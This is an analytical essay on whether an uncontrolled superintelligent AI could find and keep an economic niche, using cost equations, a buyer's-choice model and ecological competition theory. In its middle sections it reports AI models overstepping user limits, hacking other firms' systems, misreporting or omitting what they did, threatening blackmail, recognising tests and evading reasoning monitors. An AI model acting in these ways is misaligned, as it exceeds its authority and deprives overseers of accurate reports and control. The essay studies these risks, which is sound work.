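# Could an Uncontrolled Superintelligent AI Find and Keep a Place in the Economy?

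## The question and the argument behind it

A superintelligent system is an artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics to negotiation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts from more than 30 countries, traces worry about losing control of such a machine to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Most writers since then have asked what an uncontrolled superintelligence could do and what it would aim at. A few have asked who would pay for the chips, electricity and repairs it would need for as long as it ran. The sceptics among them think that nobody would choose to supply a machine that does not take instructions, and that cheaper rivals would win whatever work it could sell. If they are right, an uncontrolled superintelligence might be possible to build but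 have no lasting place in the economy.

### What the terms mean

"Superintelligence" has competing definitions, and the choice between them affects the argument. *Article II*, the definitions clause of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to restrict AI development, uses the word only for an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That would prejudge the economic question, because such a powerful system could presumably seize the electricity it needed. A definition based on cognitive performance leaves the question open and does not require that any existing system qualify.

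American officials now use the word far more loosely. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that for now the new term means the same as the old one, so it presumably includes spam filters.

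An unconstrained system is an AI that no owner, developer or government can reliably direct, correct or stop. A controlled system is an AI of comparable type that its owner can reliably direct, correct and stop. These definitions stay close to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists loss of control among the four risks that model providers must always assess under the code.

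Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that one group can have control in a situation where another has lost it. If a thief copies a model and runs it on his own machines, the developer has lost control of that copy, but the thief directs it. For economic purposes, the thief is a bad owner of a controlled system.

Loss of control also varies in how reversible it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between the two. That difference also matters economically, because where control is merely expensive to regain, an unconstrained system lasts only until someone finds the expense worthwhile.

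"Misaligned" and "autonomous" are often used in place of "unconstrained", but they mean different things. A misaligned system has goals that its makers did not intend, and an autonomous system works without step-by-step instruction. A system can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

For misalignment alone, take a chatbot that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an early version of a leading product. One user reported a message from it that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended such messages. But the chatbot only answered what people typed, and its developer could alter it or withdraw it. (Whether it had a goal at all, or merely produced alarming text, is open to doubt. The report uses "misaligned" for unintended behaviour as well as for unintended goals.)

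In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam illustrates autonomy alone with a self-driving car that navigates roads extremely well and follows its owner's spoken instructions. The owner names the destination and the car handles every turn on the way.

A system could be unconstrained without being misaligned or autonomous, but this combination is unusual and the example has to be contrived. Suppose a group of enthusiasts want a question-answering program that no government can censor. They spread it over thousands of computers in many countries and destroy the only key that would let anyone change it. The program does nothing until someone types a question, and it answers as its makers hoped, but nobody can correct a wrong answer or take the program down.

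In practice, autonomy and a lack of control tend to occur together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that people cannot reliably control what they cannot predict, so some autonomy always means less than full control. Developers accept part of that loss on purpose, because a system with more latitude to interpret requests is less likely to carry out a harmful request, or to carry out a reasonable one in the wrong way. The distinction still matters. People pay for autonomy because it saves them work, so the growing use of AI agents, which pursue goals with little oversight, is poor evidence that anyone would pay for a system they could not stop.

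The remaining terms come from ecology and economics. A niche is the set of conditions under which a system obtains at least the resources it needs to keep running. Entry means starting to occupy a niche, and persistence means still occupying it after rivals have responded. Writers on AI safety often use "persistence" to mean the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown, for instance by copying model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new hardware. A system could be very good at this and still run out of money, because each copy on a rented machine adds to the rent.

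### How a system covers its costs

Whatever its abilities, a system keeps running only while its income covers its costs. The costs are compute (the hire or wear of the chips), energy, and upkeep, which takes in repairs, spare parts and software maintenance. Income can come from four places. Customers may buy what the system produces. An owner may subsidise it, for the sake of research or prestige or in the hope of later profit. The system may take resources, for example by breaking into other people's computers and running on them. Or it may make what it needs for itself, say by operating its own solar panels. Over any long period, then, a surviving system must satisfy

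C + S + T + P ≥ K + E + U

where C is income from customers, S the owner's subsidy, T the value of what the system takes, and P the value of what it produces for its own use, while K, E and U are the costs of compute, energy and upkeep. A customer need not be a person. Another AI system that pays in money or in computing time counts under C. Savings can cover a shortfall for a while but not for ever.

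A system can enter an economic niche and fail to persist there, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system does 1,000 jobs a day and costs $100 a day to run: $60 for compute, $25 for energy and $15 for upkeep. Its break-even price, the lowest price at which it still covers its costs, is 10 cents a job. It enters a market where the going price is 12 cents, takes in $120 a day and saves $20. After 100 days, a rival arrives with a break-even price of 8 cents, and the market price falls to that level. The system now takes in $80 a day if it keeps all its work, and loses $20. Its $2,000 of savings will last another 100 days. After that, it stops running unless it has a subsidy, resources it can take from others, or some way of making its own electricity.

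### The argument in four premises

The sceptical case runs as follows.

1. People build and run a system only if someone pays for it.
2. Nobody pays for a system they cannot direct.
3. Without a payer, a system must earn its own costs.
4. In each market where it might earn them, a specialised or controlled rival does the work more cheaply.

Therefore an unconstrained system has no niche, or only a narrow one.

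This argument is a reconstruction, and its parts come from people who were arguing for other things. Premise 2 comes from an essay by Naam, to which the writer William Hertling replied in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). Naam wrote about machines with sentience and a will of their own, which the premise replaces with "cannot direct". Premise 4 comes from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argued in a 2017 essay, now on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, that specialists would outcompete any general intelligence. The controlled rivals in that premise are an addition to his argument. Premises 1 and 3 connect the steps of the reconstruction.

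The argument needs premise 4 as well as premise 2 because paying for a system is different from paying for its output. A publisher who buys a translation at a fixed price wants to be able to check the translation but doesn't need to direct the translator. So an unconstrained system without a backer might still find customers, a possibility that premise 4 rules out.

The argument also has a gap, because the conclusion does not strictly follow from the four premises. Of the four kinds of income, premise 2 covers the owner's subsidy and premise 4 covers customers, but neither covers what the system could take or produce for itself. The word "earn" in premise 3 makes this omission easy to miss, because it suggests that a system without a backer has to sell something. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that what an unconstrained system could take or make for itself would not cover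 its costs. That may be true, but it has to be argued for.

The premises can fail separately, and they fail for different reasons.

Premise 1 is most secure when applied to building a system, which somebody has to finance. It is weaker when applied to running one, since a copy on hijacked computers uses electricity that the owners never agreed to buy. Timing also weakens the premise, because a company may pay for a system it believes it can direct and later find that it cannot. Premises 1 and 2 could both be true of that company when it paid, and the unconstrained system would still exist.

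Premise 2 is a claim about everybody, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several motives that might lead someone to free an AI deliberately: malice, a belief that less human control over AI would be good, and ethical concern among people who have grown attached to a system. It adds that nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether people who have them could direct a future system to undermine control. People may also give up control without wanting to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes "passive" loss of control, in which competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems lead people to delegate important decisions to them. A firm that does this keeps paying for a system that it could in principle direct but no longer does. Whether such a system counts as unconstrained depends on whether the firm could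 still take the decisions back.

Premise 4 claims that specialised systems beat general ones, and that a controlled system beats an unconstrained one of similar ability. Critics have disputed the first claim. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs which limit evolved minds need not limit artificial ones, and *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility of building a good generalist by networking specialists together. The second claim could survive even if the critics are right about specialists. It depends on how much money, time or performance is lost by keeping a system directable. The controlled system wins if these losses are small and buyers value being able to give instructions, but if the losses are large, the unconstrained system may produce more cheaply.

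If only premise 2 is false, a patron could keep an unconstrained system running indefinitely, whatever its rivals charged. If only premise 4 is false, the system could fund itself through sales, but somebody would still have to create it, deliberately or by accident. A single exception is enough to open a niche, so the conclusion has to allow for a narrow one. The size of that niche is an empirical question. One rich backer might sustain only one system, while a whole market in which control was expensive might sustain many.

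### Lasting and doing harm

Even if all four premises are true and the gap closes, the conclusion concerns only whether an unconstrained system can last. The damage it does depends on what it does while it is running, so a system that doesn't last could still do great harm, just as an epidemic can kill a great many people before it runs out of new hosts.

The argument also leaves open how long competition takes to reach its end result. The system in the invented example ran for 200 days, half of them after a cheaper rival had arrived. It would have run longer with larger savings or slower rivals, and a superintelligent system might need far less time than that to do something terrible. The argument is much more relevant to dangers that take a long time to develop, such as the gradual accumulation of money, hardware and influence.

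Existing AI has already caused harm without having to cover its own costs. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. AI can also cause harm without anyone losing control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses from the ordinary failures of AI products.

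Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, disruption alone can make people lose control of things they care about, such as a dependable food supply, even if no AI gains control of them. The AI responsible may be far below superintelligence. For example, an AI that wrecked a payments network before running out of money would cause people to lose control in this sense.

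An uncontrolled AI can last without doing great harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says that extinction or catastrophe will not always follow even when control is impossible to regain, though it says most such futures are likely to be bad. The enthusiasts' question-answering program, for example, might run for decades with nobody able to stop it and do no harm beyond giving some bad advice.

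## Whether anyone would pay for a system they cannot direct

### The argument from missing demand

The premise that nobody pays for a system they cannot direct began as a remark about consumer goods. Naam asked readers whether they would like a self-driving car with opinions of its own, which might one day not feel like taking its owner to work, ask for a raise, or refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. He asked the same about search engines, toasters and dishwashers, and concluded that there was "a huge lack of incentive" to build sentient machines.

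Naam saw two further obstacles. Nobody knew how to build a sentient machine, so a company would have to pay for research of unknown length with no obvious product at the end. If the research succeeded, the company would face awkward questions about whether it could switch its creation off, experiment on it or deny it a vote, and he doubted that any investor or university would want to deal with them.

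He did expect strong demand for machines that merely seem to have minds. People would want an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with others on their behalf. But the secretary could be "all artifice", and he thought buyers would probably prefer that.

Naam first published the essay as a guest post on the blog of Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer (SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* responded to it in February 2014). Stross had made a similar case in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011). He argued that people who spend years developing a machine want useful work from it, so they will leave out the human traits that get in the way. These included laziness, emotional instability, sleeping about 30% of the time and "having motivations of its own". He didn't want his car to argue with him about where to go, his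 robot housekeeper to spend the day watching sport, or an abandoned software project to sue him for maintenance.

Stross also described a machine he thought people might want instead, an idea he credited to the novelist Karl Schroeder. Its sense of self would centre on the person it served, so it would treat that person's needs as its own and have no competing interests. Bill Garthright, a blogger who quoted the essay at length, asked who decides when the machine's idea of a person's needs differs from the person's own. Even a machine without selfish motives can therefore be hard to direct.

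### Sentience, volition and control

Naam wrote mainly about sentience, the capacity to feel, and Stross about consciousness and volition, which means having motives of one's own. These traits are different from being beyond anyone's control. A guide dog has feelings and motives, and it follows instructions well enough for blind people to trust it in traffic. A computer worm has neither, but its author may be unable to recall it once it has spread.

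The car example also applies to an uncontrolled AI. Buyers are put off because the car may not go where they tell it to, and it would be just as useless if the cause were a software fault. The ethical obstacle mostly does not apply, because it matters only if the machine can feel or people believe that it can.

The point about research costs counts against the sceptics. Naam described sentience as an extra that somebody would have to pay to add, so a company that spends nothing on it gets a machine without it. Control is also an extra, so a company that spends nothing on it gets a poorly controlled machine, even if nobody asked for one. Uncontrolled systems can therefore appear without any demand for them, though enough demand for control to cover its cost could prevent this.

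The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in *Stross on Singularity*, his reply to Stross on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that most thoughtful people who expected a singularity would probably agree that designers of hand-coded AI would make it helpful and avoid human failings "where possible", but that this said little about when AI would appear or how fast it would improve. The qualification "where possible" has since become more important because developers now train their leading systems on examples and rewards, so they can't leave out a trait simply by not writing it.

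### Which forecasts held up

Naam argued that a lack of incentives meant "very little strong AI work is happening". That forecast has failed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that it likely marked the onset of artificial general intelligence. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI had long pursued this goal, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's description of a product it sells doesn't settle whether Astra qualifies, but companies plainly did find a reason to aim for general ability.

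Stross's inference has fared no better. He thought that superintelligent AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, and that human-equivalent AI was unlikely because so much of human nature is useless to an employer. Developers have since got a great deal of ability without the sleep or the taste for televised sport. (Laziness did come back in a way. OpenAI uses the term "model laziness" for an AI that stops short of finishing a task.)

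Both men did much better at describing what people would buy. Naam's AI secretary is close to the product that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises, which fills in online forms, updates customer records and organises calendars. Stross predicted "increasingly solicitous machines", a phrase quoted in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) that fits current assistants well. He also predicted that AI would have no take-off, fast or slow, which is still an open question. This record is evidence against the claim that missing demand would hold AI back, but it fits better with the claim that customers want machines that do as they're told.

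### A model of the buyer's choice

How much a buyer should care about control depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a system does what the buyer wants with probability p. When it does, the buyer gains a benefit B, and when it doesn't, the buyer gets no benefit and suffers a loss L. The expected value of the system to the buyer is then

V = p × B − (1 − p) × L

A buyer might have to choose between a controlled system that is worth 100 when it obeys and obeys 99% of the time, and an unconstrained one that is worth 130 when it obeys but obeys only 90% of the time. If each failure does 500 of damage and the buyer bears all of it, the controlled system is worth 99 − 5 = 94 and the unconstrained one 117 − 50 = 67. If the buyer bears only 100 of that damage and other people bear the rest, the values become 98 and 107, so the buyer would choose the unconstrained system.

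| Loss the buyer bears per failure | Value of controlled system | Value of unconstrained system |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94 | 67 |
| 200 | 97 | 97 |
| 100 | 98 | 107 |
| 0 | 99 | 117 |

A buyer who would bear more than 200 of the damage, or 40% of the total, prefers the controlled system, and one who would bear less prefers the uncontrolled system. A buyer who would bear only 100 gains 9 by switching to the uncontrolled system, but the switch raises the expected harm to everyone else from 4 to 40, which leaves people as a whole 27 worse off.

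The numbers are invented, and the model is crude. It leaves out price, though a difference in price would only add to or subtract from the gap. It also treats an unconstrained system as one that fails a little more often, though the defining problem with such a system is that nobody may be able to stop it once it has failed. Suppose that one failure in a hundred continued unchecked and cost 50,000. The average loss per failure would roughly double, and the value of the unconstrained system to a buyer who bore all the losses would fall from 67 to less than 18.

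Even so, under the model, the premise that nobody pays for a system they cannot direct is too strong. It holds for buyers who bear most of the damage but may fail for others.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that buyers should favour AI systems that pursue goals to a moderate degree. A goal-directed system saves its user from deciding each step, but one that pursues a badly specified goal too thoroughly will do things the user regrets. Grace offers as minor evidence that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that the degree of goal-pursuit buyers favour is probably still higher than would be best for society, since some of the side effects harm other people.

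### When capability brings poor control with it

Buyers may pay for a system they cannot direct because they want a capable one, and the same trait can make a system both capable and hard to control. An agent that pushes past obstacles will finish more jobs, but it may also push past obstacles that are there on purpose, such as a password or a rule about asking the manager first.

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release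 over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It had, however, become less "lazy". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

The decision partly supports the premise. OpenAI had a more capable product nearly ready and judged it unfit to sell, largely because it didn't stay within its instructions. But OpenAI decided this before customers could buy the model, so nobody knows how many would have. The company was also under scrutiny after its agents had broken into another firm's systems that summer, and it might have been less strict otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra was also far from unconstrained, since OpenAI could keep it off the market.

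OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

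Poor communication with users about completed work was one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so the results don't show how much of that fault it had fixed. They do show that OpenAI was willing to sell a model that was worse than GPT-6 in this respect. Sellers and buyers seem to want enough control for the task, which is less than the premise might suggest.

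In the buyer's-choice model, only a large advantage in capability can outweigh poor control. A buyer who bears the full loss of 500 would need the unconstrained system to be worth more than 160, compared with 100 for the controlled one. A superintelligent system might well exceed that value in fields such as drug discovery, where a single success is extremely valuable, but this seems much less likely in bookkeeping.

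Reputation is probably the best protection, because a large developer sells to the same businesses month after month and loses future sales when its agents misbehave. Liability helps if the buyer can recover losses from the seller, though software contracts commonly cap what the seller owes. An insurer can also make cover conditional on keeping an agent away from payments or passwords. All three work best when somebody notices the failure and the firm survives it.

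### What control costs, and who can skip it

Keeping a system directable takes money, time or performance, and a rival that skips this can offer more for the same price. In the example, control reduces the benefit of a successful job from 130 to 100. A buyer who bears the full 500 in damage would still choose the controlled system if control cut that benefit as low as 73. One who bears 100 would accept a cut only to about 109. Even a buyer who bore none of the damage would accept a cut to about 118, because the uncontrolled system delivers nothing on the one job in ten it ignores. So buyers will pay for some control out of self-interest, but perhaps not for as much as other people need.

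OpenAI's delays in the autumn give a rough idea of how much time can be lost. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* records that the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days while it repaired its security, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it cut off the models' internet access, which presumably slowed some work.

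OpenAI stayed near the front despite these delays. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed Anthropic's most powerful model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. An independent index put the two companies' models about level, according to thezvi. That suggests a leading company can lose a few weeks without falling behind. It is weaker evidence that a company could lose a year, or stop every few months, and keep its position. Buyers also have cheaper alternatives. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first on legal and tax benchmarks at less than half the price of frontier models.

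But Anthropic and Google spend money on control too. Competition among such companies can't show what would happen if one of them dropped control altogether, which is the case at issue in this reply.

Control can also make a product more valuable. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model" and told customers that they could delegate tasks with greater confidence. Customers who trust an agent can stop checking every step of its work, and the savings may offset part of the cost of control. The argument that people would buy an uncontrolled system is strongest where customers wouldn't notice the benefits of control, for instance when it only stops the system from harming strangers.

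Liability can remove the rival's advantage by making it pay for the damage it causes. In the example, a firm that switched to the unconstrained system and had to compensate outsiders would owe an average of 40 per job, compared with 4 under the controlled system, and its gain of 9 would disappear. Liability works on firms that a court can find and that have something to lose, but it works badly on a rival in a country that won't enforce the judgment or on an anonymous group with rented servers. Reputation has much the same limits, since an anonymous group can change its name.

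Rivals could instead agree to slow down together, so that none of them lost ground by spending on control. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that pacing development would make sense. But agreements between rivals to limit output are generally suspect under competition law, and for good reason, because a few companies allowed to act together could gain a great deal of power. Such an agreement also wouldn't bind anyone who didn't sign it.

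### Harm to people outside the sale

A purchase can be sensible for the buyer but bad overall when the damage falls on people who took no part in the sale. Economists call such damage an externality, and pollution is the usual example. Markets can often handle small externalities. If a delivery firm's software agent keeps jamming the network of the shop next door, the two owners can negotiate a solution. If the agent jams networks all over a city, private bargaining would not work, but the government can impose a rule.

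The difficulty grows when the harm crosses borders, because no single government can impose the rule. It also grows if the profits come now and the harm comes years later, after the politicians who might have acted have left office. If experts disagree about whether the harm will come at all, even a willing government may hesitate. The danger that some people see in uncontrolled superintelligence has all three features. Each company can reason that if it holds back, a competitor will take the market and the danger will remain. An engineer who is thinking of resigning can reason the same way about a replacement. They might all accept a large loss of income to reduce the danger and still have no reason to act first.

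This argument shows that markets could supply too little control even if every buyer were well informed, but not that they will supply systems with no control. An AI that escaped its owner would usually harm the owner as well as strangers, and in the buyer's-choice model, the buyer switches to the uncontrolled system only when the buyer's share of the damage is small.

A milder case of harm to outsiders arose in November 2026. OpenAI had limited its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted security teams, saying that the risk was too high for general release. PYMNTS reports that within two weeks the company put models with comparable capabilities on open sale, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their own defenders. Customers get the capability, while some of the risk falls on banks that may never have bought the model. The versions on general sale still refuse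 some requests, and OpenAI planned to keep the most permissive settings for a smaller approved group. An attacker who succeeds in directing such a model has a controlled system, so this is a case of misuse, but the externality has the same form as it would with an uncontrolled system.

Full liability would in principle put the whole loss back on the buyer and restore the values of 94 for the controlled system and 67 for the unconstrained one. In practice, a buyer can lose no more than it owns. A firm with assets of 150 can lose at most 150, whatever a court orders, so the unconstrained system is worth 102 to it and the controlled one 97.5. Small firms and desperate ones are therefore the most likely buyers of badly controlled systems. Victims may also struggle to prove which system harmed them. Liability would provide no compensation for a catastrophe on the scale that some writers fear,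 because nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

Compulsory insurance can solve part of the problem, since an insurer can pay claims that would bankrupt the buyer. It also gives buyers a reason to prefer the controlled system, provided the insurer can tell the two systems apart. A fair premium, before the insurer's expenses, would be 5 for the controlled system and 50 for the unconstrained one, which brings the values back to 94 and 67. But if the insurer can't tell them apart and charges everyone an average of 27.5, the controlled system is worth 71.5 and the unconstrained one 89.5, so the insurance would encourage buyers to choose the unconstrained system rather than deter them.

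In late 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. From January 2026, insurers in the United States could also add standard, optional exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. These exclusions apply to AI broadly, including well-behaved products, so they are a sign that insurers find AI losses hard to price rather than a judgment about unconstrained systems in particular.

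How a lack of insurance affects a buyer depends on how rich the buyer is. A large company without insurance pays for its own failures, so it has more reason to insist on control. A small company may take the risk, knowing that it can go bankrupt, and its victims would then have no insurer to claim from.

A seller's concern for its reputation protects people least when they aren't its customers, because they can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. They can still cause a scandal, and a company that depends on public goodwill may respond to one.

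### Control that buyers cannot see

All of these calculations assume that the buyer knows how often each system obeys. A modest overestimate of the unconstrained system's obedience could lead a buyer who bears the full loss of 500 to choose it. The system obeys 90% of the time, but the buyer will prefer it to the controlled system if they believe the rate is above about 94.3%.

Sellers have a strong incentive to encourage that error, and outsiders have trouble checking their claims. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. It reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the commercial product, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that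 tests advanced models, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain.

Both results may be correct, since the tests set different tasks under different conditions. But a customer who had read only the announcement would have formed too simple a view.

A trial could expose a system that often disobeys, but rare disasters are much harder to detect. A system that obeys 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 independent jobs without a failure, and about a 4% chance of getting through 30, so a month's trial would expose most such systems. But a system that causes a disaster once in a thousand jobs on average has a 37% chance of completing a thousand without one. Trials also mislead if a system behaves differently when it can tell that it is on trial. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising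 when it was being tested.

Buyers who can't tell whether a system is under control won't pay extra for control, so sellers who spend money on it will lose out to those who don't. A warranty can help, because a seller who promises to cover the cost of failures will lose money on a system that often disobeys. Buyers can therefore treat the warranty as evidence of control, though it is weak evidence if the seller would go bankrupt before paying. An insurer with access to the system can run far more tests than a single customer could and set its premium by the results, so buyers can learn from the premium without seeing the tests. Buyers lose this protection where the insurer's policy excludes AI.

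Reputation helps buyers judge frequent, visible failures, such as missed deadlines or invented figures, but it helps little with a failure so rare that they would first see it when it caused a disaster.

### Demand for models with safeguards removed

Many people already seek out AI models without safeguards, which might look like direct evidence against the premise. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Other people alter these models so that they no longer refuse requests, then share the results. Public repositories list thousands of such copies.

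These users mostly want more control for themselves. A safeguard of this kind lets the developer overrule the user, so removing it leaves a model that follows the user's instructions more often. The user can also switch the model off, since it runs on hardware they own or rent. In the terms used here, it is a controlled system, perhaps with a bad owner. Naam's car buyer, who wanted a car that doesn't refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods, had a similar motive.

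Downloads are also a poor measure of what anyone would pay, because most of the copies are free and someone who tries one out of curiosity counts the same as a daily user. The popularity of such models does show that many people will drop a protection that largely benefits others, as the buyer's-choice model predicts when the user bears little of the harm. Better evidence against the premise would be someone continuing to pay a system's electricity bill after knowingly giving up any power to direct it or turn it off.

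## What ecological models say about competitors for one resource

An AI system that found willing customers would still have to keep them when a cheaper rival arrived. Ecologists have worked on a similar problem for about a century, studying how species compete for food as firms compete for customers. Their models make it much clearer what the sceptics need to assume, although the models would need some changes to apply to AI.

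### Fundamental and realised niches

In 1957 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed treating a species' niche as a region in a space with one axis for each condition that matters to the species, such as temperature, salinity or the size of its food. The fundamental niche is the region in which the species could survive and reproduce without competitors. The realised niche is the part it occupies when competitors are present.

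Joseph Connell showed the difference on a Scottish shore a few years later. A small barnacle called *Chthamalus* lived only on the upper rocks. When Connell removed a larger barnacle, *Balanus*, from the rocks below, *Chthamalus* survived there too. *Balanus* normally crowds *Chthamalus* out of everywhere but a strip near the high-tide mark, where *Balanus* dries out and dies.

A superintelligent system's fundamental niche might include much of the economy. The sceptics can accept this and still hold that its realised niche would be small or empty, because rivals would occupy most or all of it. The fundamental niche may also be smaller than the system's abilities suggest. If hospitals refuse to do business with a system that nobody can direct, it can't earn anything from them even if it has no rivals.

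### Competitive exclusion

Two competitors that depend on the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely under constant conditions. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion and associate it with the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, who published his experiments in 1934. Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in tubes with a regular supply of food. Each species did well alone, but when he put them together, one died out. A third species lived alongside one of the first two because it fed mostly at the bottom of the tube while its competitor fed higher up.

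The biologist Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant that if two populations occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the slower one eventually becomes extinct. He added that no two real processes are exactly equal, so one population will always be slower.

Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to his balance. However small the difference in interest, the depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money.

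The illustration also shows how slow exclusion can be. If the two depositors start with equal sums and the bank pays interest once a year, the favoured depositor needs about 47,000 years to get 99% of the money. That is short in geological time, which Hardin had in mind, but too long to matter to a company or a government. The sceptics' argument therefore requires rivals that are better by a margin large enough to matter within the period they care about.

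Hardin acknowledged that nobody could prove or disprove the competitive exclusion principle by experiment. When two similar species coexist, a believer in the principle looks for a hidden difference between them and usually finds one. Hardin compared the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists can test only as part of a larger theory. So the principle can't establish that an unconstrained AI system and a controlled one are complete competitors. Showing that they are requires looking separately at what each one needs and who supplies it.

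Even when exclusion happens, the winner may be hard to predict. Hardin described more than a decade of experiments in which Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied, even though the experimenters kept the environment as constant as they could.

Nature also has many apparent exceptions. Dozens of species of plankton share the same water and the same scarce nutrients, possibly because conditions change before any one species can eliminate the others. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, pointed out that closely related plants with extremely similar needs often grow together in the harshest parts of the Arctic. The physical environment there frequently overrides competition. A weaker competitor could likewise survive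 in a market where conditions change every few months, as they have in the AI market.

The mathematical result that only one species survives per resource is a special case. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. They found that earlier proofs to the contrary had all assumed that each species' growth rate is a linear function of the resources, so that each extra unit of food adds equally to growth. Real organisms get full, and firms run into limits too, so growth need not be linear for either.

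### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard equations for two competitors in the 1920s and early 1930s:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are their rates of change over time. r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per head that each population would have without crowding. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the largest population of each kind that the environment could support alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one more member of population 2 slows the growth of population 1, compared with one more member of population 1. α₂₁ measures the effect of population 1 on population 2 in the same way.

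For AI, N₁ could be the number of running copies of a system, and K₁ the number that paying customers would support if the system had no rival. If α₁₂ is 1, a rival's copy takes as much of the system's business as another copy of the system would. If α₁₂ is 0.5, the rival's copy takes half as much, perhaps because it can do only half of the jobs.

The outcome depends on two inequalities. Population 1 can grow from small numbers in an environment full of population 2 if K₁ > α₁₂K₂, and population 2 can do the same against population 1 if K₂ > α₂₁K₁. If both hold, the two coexist. If only one holds, the population that satisfies it excludes the other. If neither holds, whichever is well enough established at the start excludes the other.

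Suppose K₁ is 1,000 and K₂ is 800. With both coefficients at 1, the first inequality holds (1,000 > 800) and the second fails (800 < 1,000), so population 1 rises to 1,000 and population 2 disappears. With both coefficients at 0.5, both inequalities hold (1,000 > 400 and 800 > 500), and population 1 settles at 800 and population 2 at 400. At those sizes, the total pressure on each population equals its capacity: 800 + 0.5 × 400 = 1,000 for population 1, and 400 + 0.5 × 800 = 800 for population 2.

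| Both competition coefficients | Outcome with capacities of 1,000 and 800 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Coexistence at 800 and 400 |
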